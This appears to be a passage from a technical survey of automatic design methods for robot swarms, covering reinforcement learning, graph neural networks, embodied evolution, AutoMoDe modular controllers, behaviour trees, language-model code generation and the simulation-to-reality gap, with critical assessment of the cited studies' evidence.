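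A simulator can calculate this by rerunning the mission without the robot. Wilhelm and Hughes use a similar comparison in evolution, testing a swarm with and without a candidate robot design. Robots learning on their own can't replay the mission, so they have to estimate it. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) have each robot measure how long it takes to resolve an impending collision (C) and how long it then works undisturbed (P). A selfish reward would be P − C. Their reward, derived from the difference reward, also subtracts a term that grows with the number of other robots, so time lost to collisions counts more heavily in a larger swarm.

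### Any number of neighbours

A standard network has a fixed number of inputs, but a robot may have two neighbours now and nine a moment later. Graph neural networks handle this by processing each neighbour with the same small network, g, and adding up the results:

action = f( own readings, g(neighbour 1) + … + g(neighbour k) )

The sum has the same size whatever k is, and the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. EvoStick's combined arrow is a simple version of the same idea, in which a person chooses g in advance. The arrow loses information because two equally distant neighbours on opposite sides cancel out. A learned g can produce many numbers for each neighbour, so it can preserve such differences.

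Because nothing in the network depends on the size of the group, designers can train it on a small group and use it on a larger one. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) reports a policy trained on five simulated agents that had to reach individual targets without colliding. The total reward was 274 with five agents, 371 with seven and 503 with ten, so the reward per agent fell only from about 55 to 50 when the group doubled in size. A variant with a centralised critic scored only 150 with five agents, so global information in training does not always help.

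Designers can also build symmetries into the network. A flock should behave the same way whether it is heading north or east, but an ordinary network has to learn this from examples. In *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Transue and Wang (2025) built in this symmetry and obtained comparable flocking with 70% less training data and 75% fewer weights.

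Tests of these networks on real robots have been small. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) describes two small drones chasing a third with a policy trained only in simulation. When the experimenters disabled one pursuer partway through, the other continued the chase. However, the system tracked all the drones in a common frame of reference, whereas robots in a swarm rely on local sensing. The pursuers and their target also flew at different heights, and a separate rule paused any drone that another approached too closely, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the network itself would avoid collisions.

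### Evolution on the robots themselves

Embodied evolution is the evolutionary form of on-line design, as in the experiment by Watson and colleagues on the electrified floor. In a typical scheme, each robot stores several sets of weights, called genomes, and runs one for a while. When robots meet, they exchange genomes, sometimes mutating or recombining them, and each robot then selects another genome to run.

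Trials on real robots are slow. If 20 e-pucks each tested a genome for two minutes at a time, they would complete 600 trials an hour, or 1,800 on a three-hour battery charge. That is less than 1% of the runs in EvoStick's budget. Each genome's score also depends on which genomes the robot's neighbours are running.

Memory can also limit learning on the robot. The e-puck2, a newer version of the e-puck, has 192 KB of working memory, according to Shtossel and Kaminka. If a robot records which of the 24 cells around it are occupied and learns a separate response to every pattern, it must store 16,777,216 cases. They propose using a small separate learner for each direction, which reduces the number of cases to 48. In simulated foraging with eight directions, this performed about as well as learning from complete patterns.

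Because robots can score genomes only on local information, some experiments drop the explicit objective function. Robots lose energy when they act and gain it from certain outcomes, and a genome spreads if it keeps its robot running long enough to pass on copies. In one self-assembly experiment that Kuckling reviews, robots passed on their genomes when they physically connected, so selection favoured robots that connected often. Dropping the objective function makes the result harder to predict, because selection favours any behaviour that helps a genome spread, whether or not it serves the user.

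After off-line design, engineers can simulate the controller repeatedly or study its weights before deployment. With embodied evolution, the final controller does not exist before deployment, but engineers can inspect the starting genomes, the evolutionary algorithm and any fixed limits on the robots' actions. They can also simulate the whole process, but each run may produce different controllers, depending on which robots meet and when.

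### The case for and against networks

Designers who use neural networks need to assume little about how a mission should be done. They supply the sensors, actuators and a score, and the same method can work for missions as different as gathering and foraging. Kuckling writes that a neural network can map all possible sensor inputs to all possible outputs, so it can in principle handle any mission within the robots' abilities. EvoStick's network has only 50 weights and can't represent every such mapping, but larger networks come much closer.

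This freedom can lead to useful strategies that nobody specified. In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing*, van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated robots to move towards higher values of a quantity such as light or temperature. They evolved just 18 of the neural network's weights and left the rest random. Each robot had no memory and could measure the value only at its own position, so it could not work out alone which way the value rose. The score was the average value at the robots' positions and gave no credit for moving together, but the swarm evolved to move collectively and solved the task.

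The same freedom allows a network to exploit errors in the simulator. If simulated robots slide along walls more easily than real ones do, weights that rely on sliding can score higher than weights that avoid the walls. The score does not distinguish a good strategy from one that works only because of a modelling error, and a network with more weights has more ways to fit such errors.

A network also contains no readable rules. Someone can tell from EvoStick's 50 weights that a robot turns away from obstacles, but not what 20 such robots will do together. With 353 weights and a hidden layer, even one robot's behavior is hard to work out. No line of the controller corresponds to "stay off the black floor", so there is no single place to check or correct that behavior.

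Designers can reduce this freedom without giving up the network. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, argue that black-box policies offer little explanation of why a collective behaviour appears. Their network therefore doesn't set speeds directly. It sets bounded parameters in a formula for the robot's velocity:

v = ω₁b₁ + … + ω_K b_K − (D/ρ)∇ρ

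Each b is a prewritten influence, such as attraction to a target or repulsion from an obstacle, and the network chooses its weight ω. In the last term, ρ is the local density of robots and ∇ρ points towards more crowded areas, so a larger D makes robots spread out more strongly. The network also sets the rates at which robots switch between phases such as searching and returning. Jin and colleagues tested the system in simulation on foraging, moving in formation, and search and rescue, then tested the main behaviours on real e-pucks. An engineer can tell from the parameters whether a robot is heading for a target or moving out of a crowd. But people have to write the influences beforehand, and the robots can move only in ways that combinations of them allow.

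## Assembling a controller from prewritten modules

In AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design, people write a set of small program modules once for a type of robot. A search algorithm then selects modules, connects them and sets their parameters for each mission. Unlike the system by Jin and colleagues, AutoMoDe has no neural network. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced the approach along with Vanilla, a first method for the e-puck robot. Chocolate, from the 2015 study, uses the same modules with a better search algorithm.

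### Twelve modules

Vanilla and Chocolate have six behaviours, which set the robot's wheel speeds:

| Behaviour | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Drives straight; at an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random time |
| Stop | Stands still |
| Phototaxis | Drives towards a light, or straight on if it sees none |
| Anti-phototaxis | Drives away from a light, or straight on if it sees none |
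| Attraction | Drives towards its neighbours |
| Repulsion | Drives away from its neighbours |

Six conditions determine when a robot changes its behaviour. Three are triggered by black, grey and white floor, respectively. Two depend on the number of neighbours, with one more likely to trigger when many robots are nearby and the other when few are. The last triggers at random with a fixed probability.

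Many modules have parameters that the search sets. In *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* (Bozhinoski and Birattari, 2022), for example, an exploring robot turns for a random number of control steps between 0 and τ. The search can choose any τ up to 100, so a turn can last as long as ten seconds.

The search connects the modules into a probabilistic finite-state machine. Each state has one behaviour, and each exit from a state has a condition and a destination. At every control step, the robot carries out the behaviour of its current state and then checks the exits. If one condition is true, the robot moves to that exit's destination, and if several are true, it picks one at random. A machine has at most four states, with at most four exits each, but a rough count still gives more than 10¹⁶ ways to arrange the modules before setting any parameters. Nobody can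 test every arrangement the way Gauci and colleagues tested all their wheel speeds.

Every behaviour except stop includes obstacle avoidance, so every controller that moves the robots has it. An engineer knows this before the search begins, whereas an evolved network might not avoid obstacles. Collisions are still possible because the proximity sensors reach only 3 cm, and two robots driving at each other at full speed cover that distance in about one control step.

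### Reading a machine aloud

Francesca and colleagues give an example of a controller with two states, attraction and stop. Each robot drives towards its neighbours and stops if the floor is black. Once stopped, it starts again with probability 0.25 at each step, or immediately if the floor is grey.

For a robot on black floor, the chance that a stop lasts exactly k steps is 0.75^(k−1) × 0.25. The average stop lasts 1/0.25 = 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The robot then drives for one step and, if the floor is still black, stops again, so it stands still for four steps out of five on average. It can travel at most 1.6 cm in each step when it moves, so its average speed is at most 3.2 cm/s. At that speed, it would take about 19 seconds to cross a black circle 60 cm wide, compared with just under four at full speed.

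The robots drive at normal speed on grey floor and slowly on black, so one would expect them to collect on the black patch. The grey-floor exit restarts a robot that has stopped just outside the patch. An engineer can also work out that lowering the probability from 0.25 to 0.05 would make the average stop last 20 steps.

The behavior of twenty such robots is harder to predict from the controller. If a cluster forms on grey floor first, attraction may hold it there, and how often that happens cannot be determined from the two states alone. Predicting the frequency takes a model of the whole swarm or many simulations.

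### Racing the candidates

EvoStick spends ten simulated runs on every network, however bad it is. Vanilla uses an algorithm called F-Race, which stops testing poor candidates early:

1. Draw a set of machines at random.
2. Draw a test case, meaning a set of starting conditions, and simulate every remaining machine on it.
3. Rank the machines on each test case so far, and use a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Drop every machine that is significantly worse than at least one other.
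4. Repeat from step 2 until one machine remains or the budget runs out.

Suppose 1,000 machines start and 900 are eliminated after ten test cases. That takes 10,000 of the 200,000 runs in the 2015 budget, leaving up to 1,900 runs for each of the remaining hundred. The finalists' scores therefore depend much less on luck than an average over ten runs would.

However, ranks ignore how large a difference is. If a machine narrowly beats its rivals on 99 test cases and fails completely on the hundredth, it comes last only once. A mean score would reflect the size of that failure, so F-Race can penalize rare disasters even less than a comparison of averages would.

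F-Race also can't improve the machines it draws at the start. It only finds the best of them, and with so many possible machines, a random draw is unlikely to include a very good one. Chocolate differs from Vanilla only in that it uses Iterated F-Race. After each race, it draws new machines, favoring ones similar to the survivors, and races those until it has used up the budget.

A simpler search may do as well. In *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, Kuckling, Stützle and Birattari (2020) started from one machine and made random changes, such as adding an exit, replacing a behaviour or adjusting a parameter. They kept each change only if it improved the score. Such a search can get stuck on a machine that no single change improves, but they found no sign that this was a serious obstacle.

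### The 2015 comparison with human designers

In the 2015 study by Francesca and colleagues, five doctoral researchers each defined one mission without knowing which design methods the study would include. Each then wrote a controller for a second mission in ordinary code and assembled one for a third mission from Vanilla's modules, with the same limits on states and exits. For the third mission, the researcher did the design work that F-Race does in Vanilla.

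The first comparison covered Vanilla, EvoStick and both kinds of human design. The second compared Chocolate with Vanilla and the designs by humans who had used modules. Each controller ran ten times per mission on 20 real e-pucks, for 200 runs in the first comparison and 150 in the second.

| Mission | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter open on one side | Vanilla and humans with modules did best | Chocolate beat humans with modules, who beat Vanilla |
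| Form the largest connected network | Humans with modules and EvoStick did best | Chocolate and humans with modules about equal, Vanilla worse |
| Cover the floor except forbidden areas | All within a few centimetres | All within two centimetres |
| Cover a square and the edge of a circle | EvoStick clearly worst, the rest similar | Chocolate had the best median, but clearly beat only Vanilla |
| Gather on a black circle | Vanilla slightly ahead of both human methods, clearly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla beat humans with modules |

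Over all five missions, Vanilla beat EvoStick and the human designers who wrote ordinary code, but lost to the human designers who used its modules. Because those designers had the same modules as Vanilla, Francesca and colleagues attributed the loss to Vanilla's search algorithm. Chocolate, which has a better search algorithm, then beat the designers who used the modules.

The researchers had expected to do their best work in ordinary code, and the advantage of the modules surprised them.

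Five people provide weak evidence for a claim about human designers. All five belonged to the laboratory that developed the software, and Francesca and colleagues say that the result doesn't extend to swarm experts in general. For each mission, one person wrote the ordinary code and another used the modules, so a difference between their controllers may reflect the people rather than the methods. Each automatic method also contributed only one controller per mission. The ten runs average out variation in starting positions and sensor noise, but not variation between designers or between searches.

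The study's conditions also limit what can be concluded from it. An experienced engineer would probably find most of the problems by testing on real robots, which the study did not allow. The study did not directly compare Chocolate with the humans who wrote ordinary code, so the claim that it outperforms them combines two comparisons. The mission rules allowed coloured patches, a light and a few obstacles, all of which the modules already handle.

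The study provides reasonable evidence that a search can match competent people using the same modules under the same restrictions, but little evidence about what a skilled team could do with more time and a real swarm.

### Why fewer options can help

Francesca and colleagues explain the advantage of modules by analogy with the bias–variance trade-off in machine learning. When a model predicts a quantity, its expected squared error has three parts:

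expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because the model is too simple. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the model were trained on a different sample of data. A flexible model tends to have low bias but high variance, because it also fits accidental features of its sample.

Off-line design develops a controller in a simulator and then runs it in a real arena, much as a statistical model is fitted to a sample and then applied to new data. A controller assembled from twelve fixed modules has fewer ways to fit the simulator's errors than a neural network does, so it may score lower in simulation but lose less performance on the real robots.

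The experiments fit this account. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) points to a "rank inversion" in the earlier results, in which EvoStick did better than Vanilla and Chocolate in simulation but worse in reality. Chocolate also transferred better than evolved networks in the 2021 tests by Hasselmann and colleagues. In the 2015 study, human designers who used modules lost less performance in the move to real robots than those who wrote ordinary code.

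The difference could also have come from the search algorithm, so Francesca and colleagues built a hybrid that used F-Race to set the weights of EvoStick's network. The hybrid never did better than EvoStick, which suggests that Vanilla's advantage came from the modules.

But the modules can do fewer things than a network, and people who knew the robot wrote them. Someone who has watched e-pucks get stuck on walls will write an obstacle-avoidance routine that works on real e-pucks. The hybrid doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Separating them would require an equally small set of modules written without knowledge of the robot. Ligot and colleagues call the bias–variance explanation a conjecture.

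Because of this restriction, the search can find only behaviour that some combination of the modules can produce. In coverage with forbidden areas, none of the six behaviours makes a robot turn back at the edge of a black circle. A controller can switch to repulsion on black floor, but the robot then drives away from its neighbours, which may take it straight across the circle. A longer search would not help. Somebody would have to write a thirteenth module, whereas a programmer working in ordinary code could add a rule to turn around in a few lines.

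### Behaviour trees

Modules can also be arranged in a behaviour tree instead of a state machine. Behaviour trees became popular through video games such as *Halo 2*. At every control step, the root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick. Conditions and actions at the ends of the branches return success or failure, and an action can also return "running" if it hasn't finished. The nodes in between direct the tick. A sequence node tries its branches from left to right as long as they return success, while a selector node does so as long as they return failure. Since every branch is a valid tree in itself, a search algorithm can move or remove one without breaking the rest.

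Ligot and colleagues built Maple, which uses Chocolate's modules and search but produces behaviour trees. The modules did not suit trees well, because a behaviour such as attraction never finishes and so never returns success or failure. Maple therefore allows only trees that work like a list of at most four items, where the robot performs each behaviour until a condition is true and then goes on to the next.

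The list can't represent even the two-state machine above. It could encode "attraction until black floor, then stop until a random trigger", but each item has only one condition, so it has to leave out the grey-floor exit. Little is lost in this case, because the random trigger restarts the robot after 0.4 seconds on average. In one of the two missions that Ligot and colleagues tested, however, Maple could not match the more complex solutions that Chocolate produced. Maple did need fewer simulations to reach satisfactory controllers, and its controllers transferred to real robots better than EvoStick's. This supports the idea that the modules matter more for transfer than the structure that connects them.

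Other researchers evolve trees from much smaller parts. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Swarm Robotics* (2018), Jones, Studley and colleagues evolved trees for a foraging swarm of Kilobots, with actions as basic as moving forward or turning. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues ran the evolution on the robots themselves. They added a small computer with a graphics processor to each of nine e-pucks, so that each robot could run several hundred simulations of the whole swarm in parallel. Each robot evolved its own population of trees and sometimes passed trees to the others.

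The swarm had to push a plastic frisbee in one direction across an arena 2 m long. The score was the frisbee's speed in that direction, relative to the robots' top speed. In some of the 20 trials, the swarm evolved very good controllers in less than 15 minutes. The robots relied on an external camera system for their compass headings and the positions of their neighbours.

Evolved trees tend to accumulate branches that do nothing. Jones and colleagues wrote rules for removing them, such as deleting any branch that a tick can never reach. To check the rules, they simulated the swarm for 60 seconds with the original tree and again with the shortened one, and required every position, sensor reading and motor command to match. They then worked out how one evolved tree solved the task and used this to improve its performance significantly.

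In the University of Bristol's announcement of the work, Winfield contrasts the approach with deep learning, where it is often almost impossible to find out why a system made a harmful decision. But a readable tree helps prevent harm only if somebody reads it in time. In the experiment, the robots ran newly evolved trees while evolution was still running, and the analysis came later. For protection in the meantime, Jones and colleagues put a fixed collision-avoidance routine above the evolved tree, where evolution could not remove it.

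*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviews behaviour trees in robotics generally and identifies a further limit. Drawing on 31 studies, it concludes that an ordinary tree usually copes only with changes that its designer foresaw and wrote a branch for. Researchers have proposed trees that grow, learn or restructure themselves during operation, and language models can now write trees, but the review found no approach that covers every need for adaptation. Changing a tree during operation also makes its readability somewhat less useful, since an engineer may have read only an earlier version.

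### New abilities, new modules

People have to extend the method before it can give robots a new ability. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) lists the steps: choose a robot, write the modules, decide how they may connect, and provide a simulator and a search algorithm. After that, the method can produce controllers for new missions without further help. *AutoMoDe-Mate* (Mendiburu, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2022), one of several such extensions, added a module for forming patterns.

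Salman and colleagues' method, Habanero, designs controllers for robots that leave trails, as ants do. An e-puck robot leaves a trail by shining ultraviolet light on a specially coated floor, which turns magenta and fades back to white in about 50 seconds. Habanero builds each controller from a set of seven behaviours and six conditions. In one mission, eight robots had to choose between a region marked with blue lights, worth two points per robot at each time step, and one marked with green lights, worth one point. The lights went out halfway through the mission.

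The swarms from Habanero gathered in the blue region and used their trails to stay there in the dark, although some robots crossed the boundary. The swarms designed by humans also found the blue region but didn't stay after the lights went out. On the real robots, evolved neural networks did about as well as a random walk. Salman and colleagues tested ten controllers per method on each mission, so unlike the 2015 study, this comparison accounts for luck in individual designs.

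No module was designed to mark a place so that robots could find it again. In another mission, where the robots had to gather, Habanero's controllers left trails only in short bursts, which kept the floor from filling up with magenta. The human designers' robots left continuous trails and got stuck in separate clusters. Knowing all the modules would not have been enough for an engineer to predict that the search would find these strategies.

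The search can also choose the hardware. Salman, Ligot and Birattari (2019), in *Concurrent design of control software and configuration of hardware for robot swarms*, used a method called Waffle that selects the controller, the number of robots and the equipment they use to detect each other. It must stay within a budget and a battery capacity, so it may have to choose between a few well-equipped robots and many simple ones. Different missions led to different hardware. However, the experiments were run only in simulation, and most of the available components were hypothetical. More recently, Wilhelm and Hughes have worked on joint design for swarms whose robots differ from each other.

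*Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) studied a swarm that shares its space with something it doesn't control, like the dog in Fiorella's garden. Five simulated shepherd robots had to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep" robots. Some sheep approached shepherds that displayed magenta lights, some fled from cyan ones, and some did both. The design methods had no access to the sheep's program, so they could discover these reactions only through simulation.

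In simulated shepherding, the modular method Pistacchio and an evolved neural network both did better than three human designers who had Pistacchio's modules. The designers mostly had their shepherd robots push the sheep robots around at close range, and seldom used the lights. The two automatic methods did not differ significantly, but the test used no real robots, so it could not show whether modular controllers transfer better from simulation to reality.

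The shepherds led the herd from the front when the sheep approached magenta, and chased it from behind when the sheep fled from cyan. When the sheep did both, either strategy worked, and Garzón Ramos and Birattari saw no clear preference. Someone who knew the mission, the modules and the objective function therefore could not have predicted whether the shepherds would lead or chase.

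## Having a language model write the controller

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including program code. It can write a robot controller within minutes from a plain description of the mission, without any simulation.

*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) distinguishes "indirect" use of language models, to write controllers, from "direct" use, where each robot consults a model during the mission. In indirect use, the model can write the controller before the robots start work or while they are operating, and the timing determines what people can inspect beforehand.

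| Use of the model | What people can inspect before the mission | What appears only during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a controller before deployment | The whole program and its behaviour in simulation | The behaviour of the real swarm |
| Writes new code while the swarm operates | The starting program, the form of the request and any automatic checks | Each new program, perhaps moments before the robots run it |
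| Makes decisions on each robot | The instructions to the model, any list of allowed decisions and the code that carries them out | Each decision |

Strobel and colleagues propose checking generated code in three steps. First, the ARGoS simulator runs the code and returns any syntax errors to the model. Next, a person watches the simulated swarm and describes what is wrong. Finally, the model looks for security flaws. They note that having a person watch the swarm is usually impossible during deployment. In an informal test, they showed GPT-4o a video of simulated robots moving at random, and it wrongly judged that they were flocking successfully.

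### From a spoken command to a behaviour tree

*CommandSwarm* (May 2026) generates behaviour trees for simulated robots before execution. The software translates the operator's command into English, and a language model then builds a tree from permitted actions and conditions.

The system makes three checks before the robots act on a command. First, a language model filters the command, rejecting requests that it classifies as unsafe or outside the swarm's intended work. After a tree is generated, a parser rejects it if it has faulty syntax or missing parts. The parser also compares every action and condition with a list of permitted ones, which catches any invented by the model that wrote the tree.

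None of these checks catches a valid tree that does the wrong thing. In one test, the robots were commanded to detect a target and freeze after reaching it. A tree that froze them as soon as they detected the target could pass all three checks. The developers did not test the filter separately, so its error rate is unknown.

They tried eleven open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, all compressed to four bits per weight:

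- CodeLlama-7B
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B
- DeepSeek-Coder-Base-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B
- EuroLLM-Instruct-9B
- Falcon3-Instruct-10B
- Meta-Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B
- Mistral-7B-v3
- Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B
- Phi-4-14B

Each model received the instructions and the list of permitted actions, along with zero, one or two examples of a command and its finished tree. After a first round with five commands, the developers tested Falcon3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder on 50 more. They then trained Falcon3 further on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. The parser accepted these shares of its output:

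| Examples supplied | Falcon3 | Falcon3 after further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

Including two examples in the prompt increased the share of trees with valid syntax more than the extra training alone did. With 50 commands, the difference between 94% and 98% is only two trees.

These figures measure how closely each tree's text resembled a reference tree. The developers did not score the trees by running them, so the figures are not mission success rates. All the models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what those could do.

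### New code for a stuck swarm

*Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, October 2025) demonstrates a swarm that replaces its own program during a mission. Its robots had to move forward in a square formation, and their starting program had no code for avoiding obstacles. The robots organised themselves into a temporary hierarchy in which one robot, called the brain, collected information from the others and steered the group.

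When the brain stopped moving forward for long enough, it sent a request to DeepSeek R1, a language model on an outside server. The request described the robots, their mission and the obstacles the robots had detected, and asked the model to find the problem and improve the code. The brain installed the program it received and sent it to its neighbours, which passed it on.

In simulation, 25 ground robots and nine flying robots completed 17 of 20 trials (85%) with 15 obstacles, though with so few trials the true success rate could be from about 62% to 97%. The only demonstration on real robots used four ground robots, two flying robots tethered to the ceiling and two obstacles.

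The published procedure runs the extracted code without checking it first. In the three failed trials, the new program no longer had the mechanism that let the brain detect when other robots were stuck, so some robots stayed behind while the rest finished. A syntax check would not have caught this. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between fixed code and code that the model may change, like the one Jones and colleagues had with their fixed collision-avoidance routine.

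The same request also produced different programs. One had each robot steer away from nearby obstacles while the brain kept the formation moving forward. Another also made the brain slow down and turn towards the side with fewer obstacles. An engineer could easily read and compare the two programs, but no one had to do so before the swarm ran them.

The hierarchy simplifies the model's task, because the model can specify the whole group's movement directly instead of finding rules for individual robots that produce it. However, under it one faulty reply can reach every robot.

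### A control interface made on request

*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) uses generated code to let a person steer a group of robots with hand gestures. The operator shows a gesture to a camera and describes what the robots should do in response. A language model then writes a state machine that links the two. During live operation, the software recognises gestures and runs the finished state machines without calling the model.

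The software compiles each piece of code before accepting it, returns faulty pieces to the model for correction and saves snapshots of the state machines. If an error occurs on a robot later, the software requests a repair. The operator can also preview the behaviour in a simulator and ask for changes before deploying it.

The preview matters because code can compile and still be wrong. In one demonstration, an operator stopped the simulated robots mid-mission and asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one horizontally. Both gestures produced the same deformation. The operator noticed, and the model corrected one line of code in a 25-second update.

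Nazzari and colleagues tested code generation in 270 trials, using 15 behaviours, six prompts for each and three language models. The result was close enough to a hand-designed version in 91.4% of trials. When the model had to create a new shape from a less detailed description, the figure was only 68.75%.

Three operators then steered 50 simulated e-pucks through three tasks: pushing a ball into a goal, squeezing through a maze, and splitting up to push two balls at once. Each operator did each task once with normal wheels and once with random errors of up to 150% of wheel speed. All 18 trials succeeded, although one operator's time on the two-ball task rose from 125 to 720 seconds with the errors.

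In the two demonstrations on real robots, four e-pucks moved through an arena in formation, and six formed a circle and changed its size. An external system tracked the robots and a base station sent their motor commands, so they were not coordinating as a swarm. The software identified 94.4% of test gestures correctly, so even a correct program can receive the wrong instruction.

### Decisions during the mission

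*LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing controller, the central-place foraging algorithm (CPFA), and has a language model make only some of its decisions. Under CPFA, robots search for items and carry them to a central zone. Each robot consults GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, after delivering an item, after returning empty-handed and after searching unsuccessfully for 60 seconds.

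When a robot is at the central zone, the model can send it back to the last place it found something, along a virtual trail that marks a known source, or to a new area. During an unsuccessful search, the model chooses whether the robot continues or returns for information. If the model's reply is late, malformed or not a permitted choice, which happened on only three of 53,189 calls, the robot follows CPFA's ordinary rule.

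The baseline was CPFA with seven parameters set by a genetic algorithm. Li and colleagues compared the two in the Gazebo simulator, using 36 combinations of team size (four to ten robots), arena size and arrangement of items. They ran ten 20-minute trials of each method per combination. The version with the language model collected more items in 33 of the 36 combinations, with an average improvement of 70%. The gain was 142% when the items lay in equal clusters, 49% when the clusters varied in size and 19% when the items were scattered at random.

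Much of this advantage may come from the choice of baseline. The genetic algorithm had tuned the baseline's parameters for only one combination of conditions, with six robots and 128 items in clusters of varying size, in an arena 8 m square. In the other 35 combinations tested, the baseline used parameters chosen for different conditions. Li and colleagues tuned it only once because each tuning took 600 hours of simulated operation.

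The language model also did better in the combination used for tuning, but the tuning had tried at most 300 sets of parameters. The model could also return to a remembered source after an unsuccessful search, which CPFA cannot do, so the comparison cannot separate the model's judgement from the value of this extra option. Including a simple handwritten rule with the same options as a third method would have helped to separate them.

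Before the mission, an engineer can read the prompt, the list of permitted choices and the code that carries them out. The list limits what any one robot can do, but not how the choices of ten robots combine. The model also gives a short reason for each choice, which the software logs. That reason has no effect on the robot and may not be what determined the choice.

A reply took 6.6 seconds on average, during which a robot at its normal speed would travel 2 m. This is acceptable for choosing where to search, but far too slow for avoiding a collision. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend a similar division of labour, in which a language model occasionally adjusts goals or settings while a fast conventional controller keeps the system stable. If δ is the error in the model's settings, and the controller responds smoothly to those settings, then

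size of the change in the control signal ≤ L · size of δ

where L measures how sensitive the controller is to its settings. This helps with a setting such as the distance between robots, where a small error has a small effect. It is less useful for a choice between continuing a search and going home. Du and Chan present their stability argument as a template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

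Strobel and colleagues tried a much freer form of direct use in simulation. Their robots had to work out whether a field contained more crops or weeds, but the prompt also allowed them to make their own ethical decisions and depart from the task. The robots correctly reported disabled wheels, a faulty neighbour and an injured person. However, the prompt had told them to discuss anything unusual, and the sensor reading for the injured person used exactly those words. An engineer who read this prompt in advance could not list the actions the robots might choose.

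### Generation compared with search

A language model can write a controller without an objective function or a simulator, while a search such as Chocolate's needs both. But somebody still has to run the generated program to find out how the group behaves, because reading the code is not enough, as the two-state machine showed.

In *GenSwarm*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably a language model can write controllers. Their system turns an instruction into a list of constraints, plans the functions that the robots need, writes them in Python and reviews the code. In one demonstration this took about six minutes. They repeated the process 100 times for each of ten tasks and counted 81% of the resulting programs as successful in simulation. They also ran generated code on real robots, with an external system supplying the information that the robots' own sensors would otherwise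 detect.

The success rate is based on tests that were less strict than the instructions. For aggregation, the instruction was to gather quickly without colliding, but the test required only that every robot end up within a fixed distance of its closest neighbour. Collisions did not affect the result, and a swarm split into widely separated pairs would pass. The instruction for another task set a minimum distance of 15 cm between robots, but the test checked only whether they reached their targets.

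Repeating an instruction did not reliably produce the same result. Du and Chan also note that language models in general can produce different outputs from identical prompts. Evolutionary search likewise returns different controllers from different random starts. With either method, engineers can save one controller and test that exact version, as long as they don't request a new one for each deployment.

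### Putting simulation in the loop

GenSwarm also runs its code in simulation and passes a video of the run to a vision-language model (one that processes images as well as text), which suggests corrections. Across six tasks, 74% of programs succeeded with this feedback and 71% without it. Each version had 600 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. GenSwarm also uses the feedback to revise one program at a time, whereas a search compares many programs by their scores.

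*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a full search in which a language model rewrites a population of programs, replacing the random mutations of ordinary evolution. A simulator scores each program by its average reward over several runs. The test task was landing a single simulated spacecraft, so it involved no interactions between robots.

*LAMARL* (2025) has a language model write the reward function and an initial policy for robots that must assemble into a shape. Multi-agent reinforcement learning then trains the robots' policy in simulation. This training optimises the collective result, but engineers can no longer predict the robots' actions just by reading the language model's code.

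*ZapGPT* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model as the judge. It evolves the behaviour of simulated cells, and the model scores how well the result matches a prompt such as "form a cluster". Scores improved significantly over 50 generations without a handwritten formula. But a search that relies on such a judge will also favour behaviours it wrongly approves, such as the random walk that GPT-4o mistook for flocking.

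## Predicting real performance from simulation

Every simulator simplifies the world, so a controller that scores well in simulation may do worse on real robots. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the cause from the effect. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, mainly in how things move and what the sensors report. The performance gap is the difference this makes to one controller's average score, J:

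performance gap of c = | J_sim(c) − J_real(c) |

Contact between objects is a major source of the reality gap. Real friction varies with speed and real surfaces deform, while simulators mostly use approximations that are quick to compute. A battery's voltage also drops under load, which makes a real motor weaker than the simulated one, but few simulators model this. Simulated people usually move in fixed patterns, so if Fiorella added customers to her simulator, they would be crude.

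Two controllers designed in the same simulator face the same reality gap but can have very different performance gaps. If the simulator models wall friction incorrectly, a swarm that stays away from the walls loses no performance to that error. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore argue that a perfect simulator is unachievable, and also unnecessary as long as the controller is robust to the remaining differences.

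### Why optimisation makes it worse

A controller's simulated score is its real score plus an error, e, that comes from the simulator:

J_sim(c) = J_real(c) + e(c)

The search picks the controller with the highest J_sim, so it favours both good controllers and ones that the simulator overrates. Suppose real scores and simulation errors vary independently among the candidates, with normal distributions of equal spread. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate in simulation is error. If the typical candidate scores 50 both in simulation and in reality, and the winner scores 90 in simulation, the winner should score about 70 on real robots.

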